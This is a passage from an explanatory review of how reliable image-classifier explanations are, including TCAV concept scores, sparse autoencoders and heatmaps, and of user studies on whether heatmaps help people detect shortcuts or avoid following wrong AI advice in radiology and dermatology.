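They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of a ResNet18 and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. A network that can barely detect screen doors probably doesn't use them to identify bathrooms. They propose using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, although an easily learned concept can still be irrelevant.

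### The comparison pictures matter too

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of scores that looked convincing but were probably meaningless. The researchers trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma and made vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. When they used random skin pictures as the comparison, the vectors identified the signs with only 50 to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when they used pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign.

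However, the new vectors for opposite signs were often closest to each other. The vector for regular blood vessels, for example, was closer to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both vectors were built using the same comparison pictures, so each partly represented "has visible blood vessels".

Nothing in the TCAV scores suggested a problem. They mostly agreed across layers, and irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The researchers still concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores for the medical signs. They recommend checking each vector's accuracy and tabulating the similarities between vectors before interpreting scores.

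The concept's vector can also encode where the concept appears in the example pictures. If the stripes are always on the left, the vector may stand for "stripes on the left". In convolutional networks, one can check for this by measuring the vector's length at each position in the layer's grid. For dark borders around skin pictures, the length was greatest at the top. Randomly flipping the example pictures improved the vector's accuracy, but its length still varied by position.

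Single-image heatmaps don't need concept pictures, so they avoid these problems, but they depend on other choices, such as the baseline for Integrated Gradients or the patches for LIME.

### When concepts overlap

A network may represent two concepts in similar directions because they often occur together. Suppose a layer has two activations and the class score depends only on triangles, with a gradient of (2, 0) in every picture. The vector for "triangle" is (1, 0). The vector for "red" is (0.6, 0.8), because many triangles in the training data were red. The sensitivity to red is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in every picture, so red gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. But moving along (0, 1), the direction of the part of "red" that is perpendicular to the triangle vector, would not change the class score.

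Comparing the score with those of random concepts doesn't catch this error, because red would pass the test in every run.

Nicolson and colleagues produced the same effect in a trained network. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles of any colour. The network found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, so it probably didn't need the colour. Yet red had a high TCAV score. When every colour was equally common for every shape, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. The first network may still have used red as slight extra evidence despite its perfect accuracy, but the overlap between red and triangles more likely explains the high score.

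A table of similarities between vectors can indicate such an overlap. Training a vector to distinguish two closely related concepts may also help, but neither method shows which of the two the network uses.

Heatmaps have a version of this problem, since they can't separate a triangle's colour from its shape.

### Different layers, different answers

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and results from different layers can conflict. In another network trained on the coloured shapes, "cross" appeared to raise the score for solid red squares in one layer and lower it in another, although both layers represented crosses well. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

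To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues used a consistency score:

$$\left| 2 \left( q - 0.5 \right) \right|$$

where $q$ is the share of layers in which the concept scores higher than random concepts do. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. If three layers out of four agree, it is 0.5. On average it was 0.87 for ImageNet and 0.84 for the coloured shapes, but 14% of the ImageNet combinations of concept and class, and 23% of the others, scored 0.5 or less.

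Conflicting results from different layers aren't necessarily errors, because the tests may measure slightly different things. A late layer may represent stripes as part of an animal's coat, while an early one represents them as a simple pattern. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. If the results conflict, it is better to report all of them than to pick the layer with the clearest score. In the melanoma network, a ruler next to the lesion seemed to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another. The vectors were almost equally accurate, so the researchers drew no conclusion about rulers.

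Grad-CAM users also have to choose a layer, and the conventional choice isn't the right one for every question.

### Tampering with the examples

Someone can also manipulate the result through the example pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that slight changes to these pictures can greatly alter a concept's score, even though people can still recognise what the pictures show. With no change to the network, corgis appeared to be important for recognising honeycombs in one experiment, and stripes no longer appeared to matter for recognising zebras in another.

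The same altered pictures also misled a second concept method, which generates images of what a neuron responds to. Pictures altered for one network also worked to some extent on others. Repeating the analysis with 70 different sets of random comparison pictures did not remove the effect, so the usual test against random pictures offers little protection.

People can also manipulate heatmaps, as Kim and colleagues note, but altering one photograph affects only that photograph's map. Altering a few dozen concept pictures can affect the explanation of a whole class. Brown and Kvinge argue that the explanation process needs its own security. For example, an auditor could independently collect a second set of concept pictures and check whether it leads to the same conclusion. A company that wanted to hide a shortcut would then have to control both sets.

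### Do automatic methods find the same concepts twice?

Sparse autoencoders don't need concept pictures, but their results can depend on the random numbers at the start of training. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders four times on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. They then paired up the features from different runs so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. These are the results for DINOv2, a large vision transformer, with 2,000 concepts:

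| Method | Stability | Share of variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 90% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 84% |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.93 | 55% |
| Their new autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% |

The researchers suggest, as a rough interpretation of the first row, that half of the concepts survive retraining and half are new. The same average could also mean that most concepts return in a noticeably different form. Either way, a list of "the concepts this network uses" might look quite different if someone repeated the analysis.

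In an ordinary autoencoder, a feature can point in any direction, including directions that no real picture produces. The fix keeps each feature close to a weighted average of real activations, which makes the features much more stable with hardly any loss of accuracy.

To test more than stability, the researchers made collages of four objects each and checked whether the autoencoder had a separate feature for each kind of object. For DINOv2, the new method identified the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for the TopK autoencoder. The collages are much simpler than ordinary photographs, but they have a known right answer.

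*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), gives another reason to test explanations against known answers. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%, although all four reconstructed about 71% of the variation. The features they found were almost exclusively the most common ones. A rare shortcut could therefore be missing from the list even if the reconstruction looks good.

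The same researchers ran a test on language models that resembles the randomisation test for heatmaps. They kept part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers used features to edit the model's behaviour. Some of the restricted features could still move a fair distance from their starting points, so they weren't entirely random. Even so, a good score on these measures is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Vision models might give different numbers.

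### Are the discovered concepts understandable?

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short description of a vision model's feature is enough to predict when the feature is active. They divided each picture into 16 patches and had a model write a caption for each patch. They then gave a language model the captions and activations for five pictures. It guessed what the feature represents and used that guess to predict the activations in ten other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 would be perfect.

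Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the autoencoders reconstructed between 89 and 99% of the variation, but the average description score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with each other, so researchers could make their autoencoder look better by choosing a favourable measure.

Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, which can leave out the texture that activates a feature. The researchers compared the language model with 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62 between their scores. This is encouraging, but it is based on only 14 pictures and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues recommend evaluating features against known concepts, which would show more directly whether "water" is the right name for a feature.

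### Changing the picture to check the cause

Many of these faults come from treating a correlation as a cause. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using image generators to produce versions of a picture with and without a concept, then checking whether the network's prediction changes. For the striped triangles, this is as easy as recolouring the red ones blue. If the network's scores for them don't change, the high TCAV score for red came from its overlap with "triangle".

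Photographs are harder to edit cleanly. An image generator that removes the bed from a bedroom may also change the lighting or fill the space with a sofa, and either could alter the prediction. One precaution is to make a similar edit that leaves the bed in place, such as replacing a wardrobe, and compare the two effects. Reporting the change in prediction for each picture is also important, because an average would hide rare or opposite effects, just as a TCAV score does.

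Heatmaps need the same check, but they can give researchers ideas for edits they hadn't planned. For example, if the list of concepts covers only parts of the animal, a few heatmaps of wolf pictures could still draw attention to snow. Researchers could then edit the snow out of a large sample of wolf pictures to measure how often the classifier depends on it.

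## Can people tell from an explanation what a model relies on?

Editing the snow out of wolf pictures shows whether a classifier depends on snow. To test whether a person would reach the same conclusion from a heatmap or a concept score, researchers use AI-focused tasks, in which participants predict the model's output, say which features it uses or try to notice a bias. Image-focused tasks, such as making a diagnosis with the model's help, don't measure whether people can tell what the model relies on.

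### The caption or the picture?

Kim and colleagues tested heatmaps on networks when they already knew roughly what each network relied on. They wrote captions such as "cab" onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each on a different version of the dataset. In one version every caption was correct, while in the others a random word replaced some or all of the correct captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. High accuracy meant that a network could classify the picture without a caption, and a large drop meant that it had relied on the caption. All four networks used the picture more than the caption for cabs. For cucumbers, which of the two a network used more depended on how reliable its training captions had been.

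Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, one trained only with correct captions and the other only with random captions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and the two heatmap methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their heatmaps and rated, on a 10-point scale, how important the picture and the caption each were to the model.

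The maps led people to the more important feature only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs and the network trained with correct captions, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more. Whenever one method's maps led people to the right feature, the other method's maps did not.

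The experiment produced about 300 answers, so chance alone could have moved the result by around six percentage points either way. It also covered only three classes and two networks, which is a more serious limit.

The accuracy test is also only an approximate guide to what a network uses. A network that can use either the caption or the picture, like the toy model that can use either ears or whiskers, would stay accurate without captions even if captions had determined some of its outputs. A map that highlighted the caption might then be faithful, but a worker who believed it would be marked wrong. This can't explain the results for the network trained on random captions, because those captions contained no information about the class. Even for that network, workers saw no clear difference in importance between the cab and the caption.

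TCAV's scores for these networks closely matched the accuracy test, but the workers never saw those scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV.

### Predicting the output for a new picture

Someone who knows what a model relies on should be able to predict what it will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants saw 12 similar training pictures: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. No participant saw a heatmap for the picture they were asked about, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

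Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, and those without maps 55.1%. That is about 8.5 pictures out of 14 instead of 7.7, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing people the network's scores for the examples made no significant difference.

It is hard to say how good 60.7% is, because 50% is not a natural benchmark for this task. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, six times correctly and four times by mistake, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, though the participants had no way of knowing this.

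Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Those with maps correctly predicted 49.2% of the false alarms and 43.8% of the misses, compared with 46.9% and 36.7% for all participants. The maps may have helped most with misses, but the researchers caution that they didn't design the study to compare types of outcome.

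The maps clearly changed what people noticed. When participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features named by those with maps were ones a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% for those without maps, who more often mentioned colour or the background. But someone who knows that legs matter for horses can't predict from that alone how far the score will fall when a fence hides them.

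### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The usefulness of heatmaps may also depend on the problem. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people and tested six heatmap methods on three problems:

- Huskies and wolves, with a network that relied on the background, as in the experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues.
- Leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape.
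- Kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which ResNet50 often confuses.

Participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones, and did this three times. They saw maps only while studying, because a map shown during the test could give away the answer. A method that just encoded the predicted label would then get a perfect score without helping anyone understand how the network works.

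One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching parts of a picture and doesn't use the network at all, in case any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds:

| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
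| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the covering-patch method helped significantly with huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves, but no method helped significantly with foxes. The husky and wolf result is better evidence than the original husky experiment, which had no comparison group and asked people whether they trusted the model.

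Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not which features it responds to there, such as pointed or narrow ears. As a rough test, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more similar.

This fits the examples in earlier sections, but there were only three problems, and the fox results were all at the same end of the scale. Anything else that sets the foxes apart, such as a less consistent network, would produce a similar pattern.

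They also measured how faithful the maps were by deleting the brightest pixels and recording how much the network's score dropped. Faithfulness didn't predict usefulness. On the two problems where maps helped, the methods that helped least were among the most faithful. A map can be accurate but too scattered for anyone to learn a rule from it.

### Estimating how accurate a classifier is

People deciding whether to use a model may want to know how often it will be right. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested this with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class ResNet50 labels correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. Each person saw maps from only one method:

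| Method | Average error in the accuracy estimate | Wrong predictions for single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than both LIME and Guided Backpropagation for the accuracy estimates, but for single photographs it was significantly better only than LIME. Part of its advantage may come from the display, because the researchers drew the Grad-CAM maps over the photograph and the Guided Backpropagation maps on their own. Everyone could still see the original photograph directly above the map.

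The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped. The 37% error rate is lower than the 50% expected from coin tosses, but if the network was right about 70% of the photographs, for example, always answering "correct" would have given an error rate of only 30%.

Participants trusted all three kinds of map about equally and were equally satisfied with them, so asking people which explanation they like would not have singled out Grad-CAM. The seven automatic measures wouldn't have either, since Guided Backpropagation did best on four of them, despite doing poorly in the tests with random weights.

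### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

The participants in the husky experiments had to work out the role of the snow for themselves, but snow was an unusually easy shortcut to spot. A watermark on a few pictures of one class is much harder to discover.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes tests on networks that researchers had deliberately trained to use a shortcut. One test compared explanations from such a network with those from a normal network, using only pictures without the shortcut. If the explanations look alike, someone checking only such pictures has no reason to suspect a shortcut. None of the explanation methods tested could conclusively reveal that a network relied on an unknown shortcut.

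The researchers also ran a user study in which they told one randomly chosen group of practitioners about possible shortcuts, but not the other. They conclude that explanations can reveal a visible shortcut if the practitioner already knows what it might be.

That is a much weaker claim than the one people usually make for heatmaps. It is still of some use, because a hospital could check maps for known problems such as metal tokens, rulers and ink. But someone who already suspects a watermark can test for it directly by editing pictures, so the map adds little except perhaps speed.

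### Convincing maps for wrong predictions

People who use a model's predictions also need to notice when one is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021; not the Kim who introduced TCAV) ran 19 studies with 950 online participants in total. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks with explanations built into their calculations. BagNet scores small regions separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the actual evidence for a class. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with prototypes, which are small patches from training pictures.

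In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed most of the model's wrong predictions, whichever explanation method they saw. Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias and warn that explanations create trust even in errors. The figures are consistent with that, but the study had no group without explanations, so participants may have expected the model to be right before they saw an explanation.

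A second task avoids this problem by showing the explanations for four possible species at once, without their names. With Grad-CAM, participants picked the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. When asked instead which species the network had predicted, participants were right 69.2% of the time when the prediction was correct and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. So the maps gave people some idea of the network's prediction even when it was wrong, but didn't help them find the correct species in those cases.

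Participants shown BagNet's maps identified the class it predicted only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, even though the predicted class is the one with the most evidence in its map. This was probably because the maps for the most likely species looked so similar.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a competing test, objects that *HIVE*'s fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. It adds that the *HIVE* studies split the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, although many prototype networks don't work that way. These are good reasons to be careful with the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, but they hardly affect the four-way choice with Grad-CAM.

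Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk uses. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning how well they had done.

### Comparing the map with the one you would have drawn

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by assuming the model sees the picture as they do. They then compare its heatmap with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The closer the match for a label, the more they believe the model chose it.

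The theory uses Bayes' rule, which combines a starting belief with new evidence:

$$P(c \mid e, x) \;\propto\; P(c \mid x)\, \exp\big(\lambda \, \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c)\big)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability people give label $c$ before they see a map, $e$ is the model's heatmap, and $e_c$ is the map people would draw for that label. The similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly people react to this similarity.

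Suppose a photograph shows a toaster with a quill pen next to it, and people initially give a 70% chance that the model labelled it "toaster" and a 30% chance that it labelled it "quill". The model's map is bright on the pen, so its similarity is 0.8 to the map people would draw for "quill" and 0.2 to the one they would draw for "toaster". If $\lambda$ is 3, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by $\exp(3 \times 0.6)$, or about 6, which raises its probability from 30% to 72%.

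The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which ResNet-50 had labelled wrongly. One group of 41 people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, and another group of 46 did the same while also seeing heatmaps. To learn what maps people would draw, the researchers had other participants outline the regions they thought mattered for each label.

Without maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, as they would if they expected the network to agree with them. With maps, they were 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. Across the photographs, the theory's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86. Some of that correlation comes from the guesses people made without maps, which the formula takes as its starting point. But in a preregistered comparison, the full formula predicted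 the answers significantly better than those guesses alone.

The average benefit in this study was about 8 points, but the network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If the two effects stayed the same but the network were wrong only 10% of the time, the average would be 0.1 × 14 - 0.9 × 3, a loss of about 1 point. Experiments that include many errors, as most of these do, can therefore make heatmaps look more helpful than they would be in ordinary use.

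The theory may also explain the fox result. Most people would probably outline the same ears and muzzle for "kit fox" as for "red fox". The model's map would be equally similar to both outlines, the two exponentials would cancel, and people would keep their original guess. The same would happen with a map that is bright only on snow, if people would outline the animal for both "husky" and "wolf". The participants in the husky experiment did learn from such maps, but they had seen several examples together with the network's predictions. The theory describes how people interpret one map and doesn't cover learning a rule from many.

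### Do global explanations do better?

In principle, a global explanation could spare people the work of finding a rule in a series of maps. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with invented animals made of blocks. One kind, Peeky, has a pair of legs moved inwards, and the other, Stretchy, has them moved outwards. By design, colour and block shape also correlated with the kind of animal, but background and posture did not.

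The researchers checked what the trained network used by changing one property at a time. Moving the legs changed its answer in 41.7% of cases, and changing the colour did so in 7.1%. Changing the background did so in 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

The main study randomly divided 240 people into three groups, and the analysis covers the 192 who understood the task and gave usable answers. One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's score. Another saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered step by step so that the network's score changes. The last group saw concepts that software had found automatically, as rows of pictures with highlighted regions. Everyone then said whether each of five properties was relevant to the network. The table shows the share of correct answers:

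| Property | Relevant? | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Participants did much worse with the concepts than with the plain grid, and worse than if they had guessed. They expected the software to highlight a relevant property completely and consistently, but it often highlighted the whole animal, which can't separate colour from shape. The concepts were also poor, since even the five that the researchers selected correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34). The result is a reason to be careful about showing people automatically found concepts as highlighted regions, but it is little evidence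 about a TCAV score for a named concept. It also doesn't show that heatmaps would have done better, because no group saw them.

The counterfactuals had no significant advantage over the grid overall, although they made the colour bias easier to find. They also changed the background, by about a tenth as much as the colour, and this convinced some people that the background mattered.

The grid of pictures and outputs did impressively well, given that anyone can make one without an explanation method. But it did not reveal the property that was hardest to see. Many participants rejected colour because they found blue animals of both kinds. They seemed to assume that a relevant property had to separate the two kinds perfectly. Participants who thought of one kind as "more likely to be blue" did better. Real shortcuts are usually imperfect too, so the same mistake could matter outside this study.

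Sixt and colleagues also mention that participants in their pilot studies said a model was fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people whether they trust a model is therefore a poor test of whether they have found its bias.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested named concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape". They combined TCAV with Integrated Gradients to score each concept's contribution on a single picture, and averaged the scores to describe the class. Then 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 pictures, including difficult ones such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, and predicted whether an Inception network's top label would be "zebra".

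| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global scores | 28 | 65% |
| Global scores and scores for the picture | 23 | 82% |

Global scores alone didn't help and may have hurt slightly. Seeing both the global scores and the scores for the picture helped a lot, and people in that group also agreed more often about what the network would do. Some said they had used the global scores to decide how much weight to give each score for the picture.

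However, no group saw only the scores for the picture, so the global scores may have contributed nothing to the improvement. The scores for the picture could also reveal the answer. For the cross between a zebra and a donkey, every concept scored zero, and the network didn't label it "zebra". A participant could learn to answer "no" whenever the scores were close to zero, without understanding anything about stripes. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during their tests to prevent this. On pictures that the network got wrong, even the combination brought no significant improvement.

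The null result for global scores is also weak evidence against them. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was about individual pictures, many of them borderline. Participants hardly needed a chart to know that stripes matter for zebras, and they couldn't use it to judge whether a particular striped animal had enough of them.

The prediction tests with CRAFT were more encouraging for concept methods. The odd-one-out test with ACE is weaker evidence, because it shows only that people can see what the pieces have in common, not that they understand how the network uses them.

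A better test of global explanations would ask about a whole class. For example, participants could estimate how many of 100 zebra pictures the network would stop labeling as zebras if someone removed the grass, and the researchers could then remove the grass and count. One group would see heatmaps, another TCAV scores, and a third only the pictures and the network's outputs.

Researchers could also repeat the caption experiment with TCAV scores in place of heatmaps. Most people could easily read a score of 0.9 for the picture and 0.2 for the caption, so they would probably do well whenever the scores were right. But they couldn't tell when a score was wrong, as with the high score for "red" in the network that recognised striped triangles.

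## Do heatmaps help people make better decisions?

A doctor who reads a mammogram with an AI's help has to decide whether the patient may have cancer. The doctor doesn't have to predict the AI's answer, because it is on the screen. In an image-focused task like this, a heatmap is useful if people make better decisions with it than with the AI's answer alone, even if they learn nothing about the model.

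### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps that measured how well people did a task. In 47 of them, researchers compared performance with heatmaps to performance without any explanation. Heatmaps had no effect in 33 of these studies, helped in 26 and did harm in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can find a benefit for some images and harm for others.

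These counts don't show how large the effects were, and Müller deliberately included weak studies. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. At least 62% tested lay people, and only 9% tested experts in the kind of image used.

Whether heatmaps helped depended a lot on the task, and less than one might expect on the heatmap method. Heatmaps fairly often helped people find out whether a model was biased, but not in the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues. They rarely helped people classify images. Two studies reported a benefit for simple images, but one compared people's performance with random guessing and the other compared the heatmaps with randomly chosen regions.

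Heatmaps mostly did not help with harder images either. For example, they made no difference when people guessed the age of a face. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but had trouble estimating an age from wrinkles. Heatmaps also did not make experts more accurate at recognising mines in sonar images.

Heatmaps helped most clearly in tasks where the main difficulty was knowing where to look. Novices who saw heatmaps while learning to tell very similar categories apart did better on a later test. Experienced chess players chose better moves with one kind of map, but two other kinds hurt their play by highlighting too few or too many positions on the board.

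Müller also found that in AI-focused tasks, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, whereas in image-focused tasks they helped only when it was right.

One likely reason is that people who have to predict a model's output usually expect the model to be right even without a map, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, so a map helps them mainly when the model is wrong. Someone who has to diagnose a patient starts from their own opinion instead. If a map makes the AI's answer more convincing, they will change their opinion more often, which raises their accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong.

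There is little evidence for the image-focused half of this pattern. Müller cites five studies for it, but only one tested decisions made with an AI's advice. In two of the others, participants predicted the model's output, and in the other two they learned categories. In the study of decisions, physicians examined photographs of the retina. Heatmaps made them more accurate only when disease was present, and led them to diagnose disease in some healthy eyes.

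### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

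| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. With this advice, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they paid less visual attention to these cases. A heatmap may not help much with this kind of error, because it often highlights very little when the network misses something.

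None of these figures measure the effect of also showing people a heatmap. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, radiologists often looked at the heatmap, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. They still had a 72% chance of making a wrong diagnosis when they consulted a wrong suggestion, and the size of their errors didn't differ significantly between the experimental groups.

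### Do heatmaps make people follow the AI more?

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with an AI that was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

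The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses would cancel out if both stayed the same size.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | -14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
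| Similar pictures | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

Accuracy rose by 5.5 points when people saw the AI's answer with a heatmap and by 4.8 points when they saw the answer alone, so the heatmap itself added only 0.7 points. The overall differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant.

The break-even point hardly moves, because each explanation increased both the gains and the losses. An explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones would have increased the gains and reduced the losses. The written explanations increased both the most. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, gives the same figures for the written explanations, about 13% and 21%.

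Wrong advice lowered accuracy more than correct advice raised it, partly because people were already right about 70% of the time without the AI. Correct advice could therefore improve only about 30% of their answers, while wrong advice could spoil about 70%. If the pictures that the AI got wrong were no harder for people than the others, then with heatmaps, correct advice fixed 31% of wrong answers (9.5 of every 30.3) and wrong advice spoiled 22% of right ones (15.3 of every 69.7). With the AI's answer alone, the figures are 28% and 21%. So people were somewhat more likely to be corrected by good advice than misled by bad advice, and the heatmap barely changed that.

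The AI was right 83.3% of the time, while people using it averaged 75.8%, so they would also have done better by copying it. According to Müller, people with heatmaps usually do no better than the AI alone.

A smaller experiment with radiologists found that heatmaps made people follow wrong advice much less. Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports. The AI rated each mammogram on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Here is how often the changed ratings misled them:

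| | AI's rating only | AI's rating and Grad-CAM heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI's rating shown first: radiologist followed it | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| AI's rating shown second: radiologist changed a correct rating to match it | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The heatmaps may not be the only reason for this improvement. Every radiologist first read the mammograms without the AI, then with its ratings, and then with its ratings and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. By the time they saw heatmaps, they had read each mammogram twice and had used an AI that was often wrong. They may have remembered some cases or learned to trust the AI less. The researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the heatmaps by showing half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second round.

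The estimated benefit is also smaller in the statistical model than in the raw counts. The adjusted odds ratio for following a wrong rating shown first is 0.56, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, compared with 18% in the raw counts.

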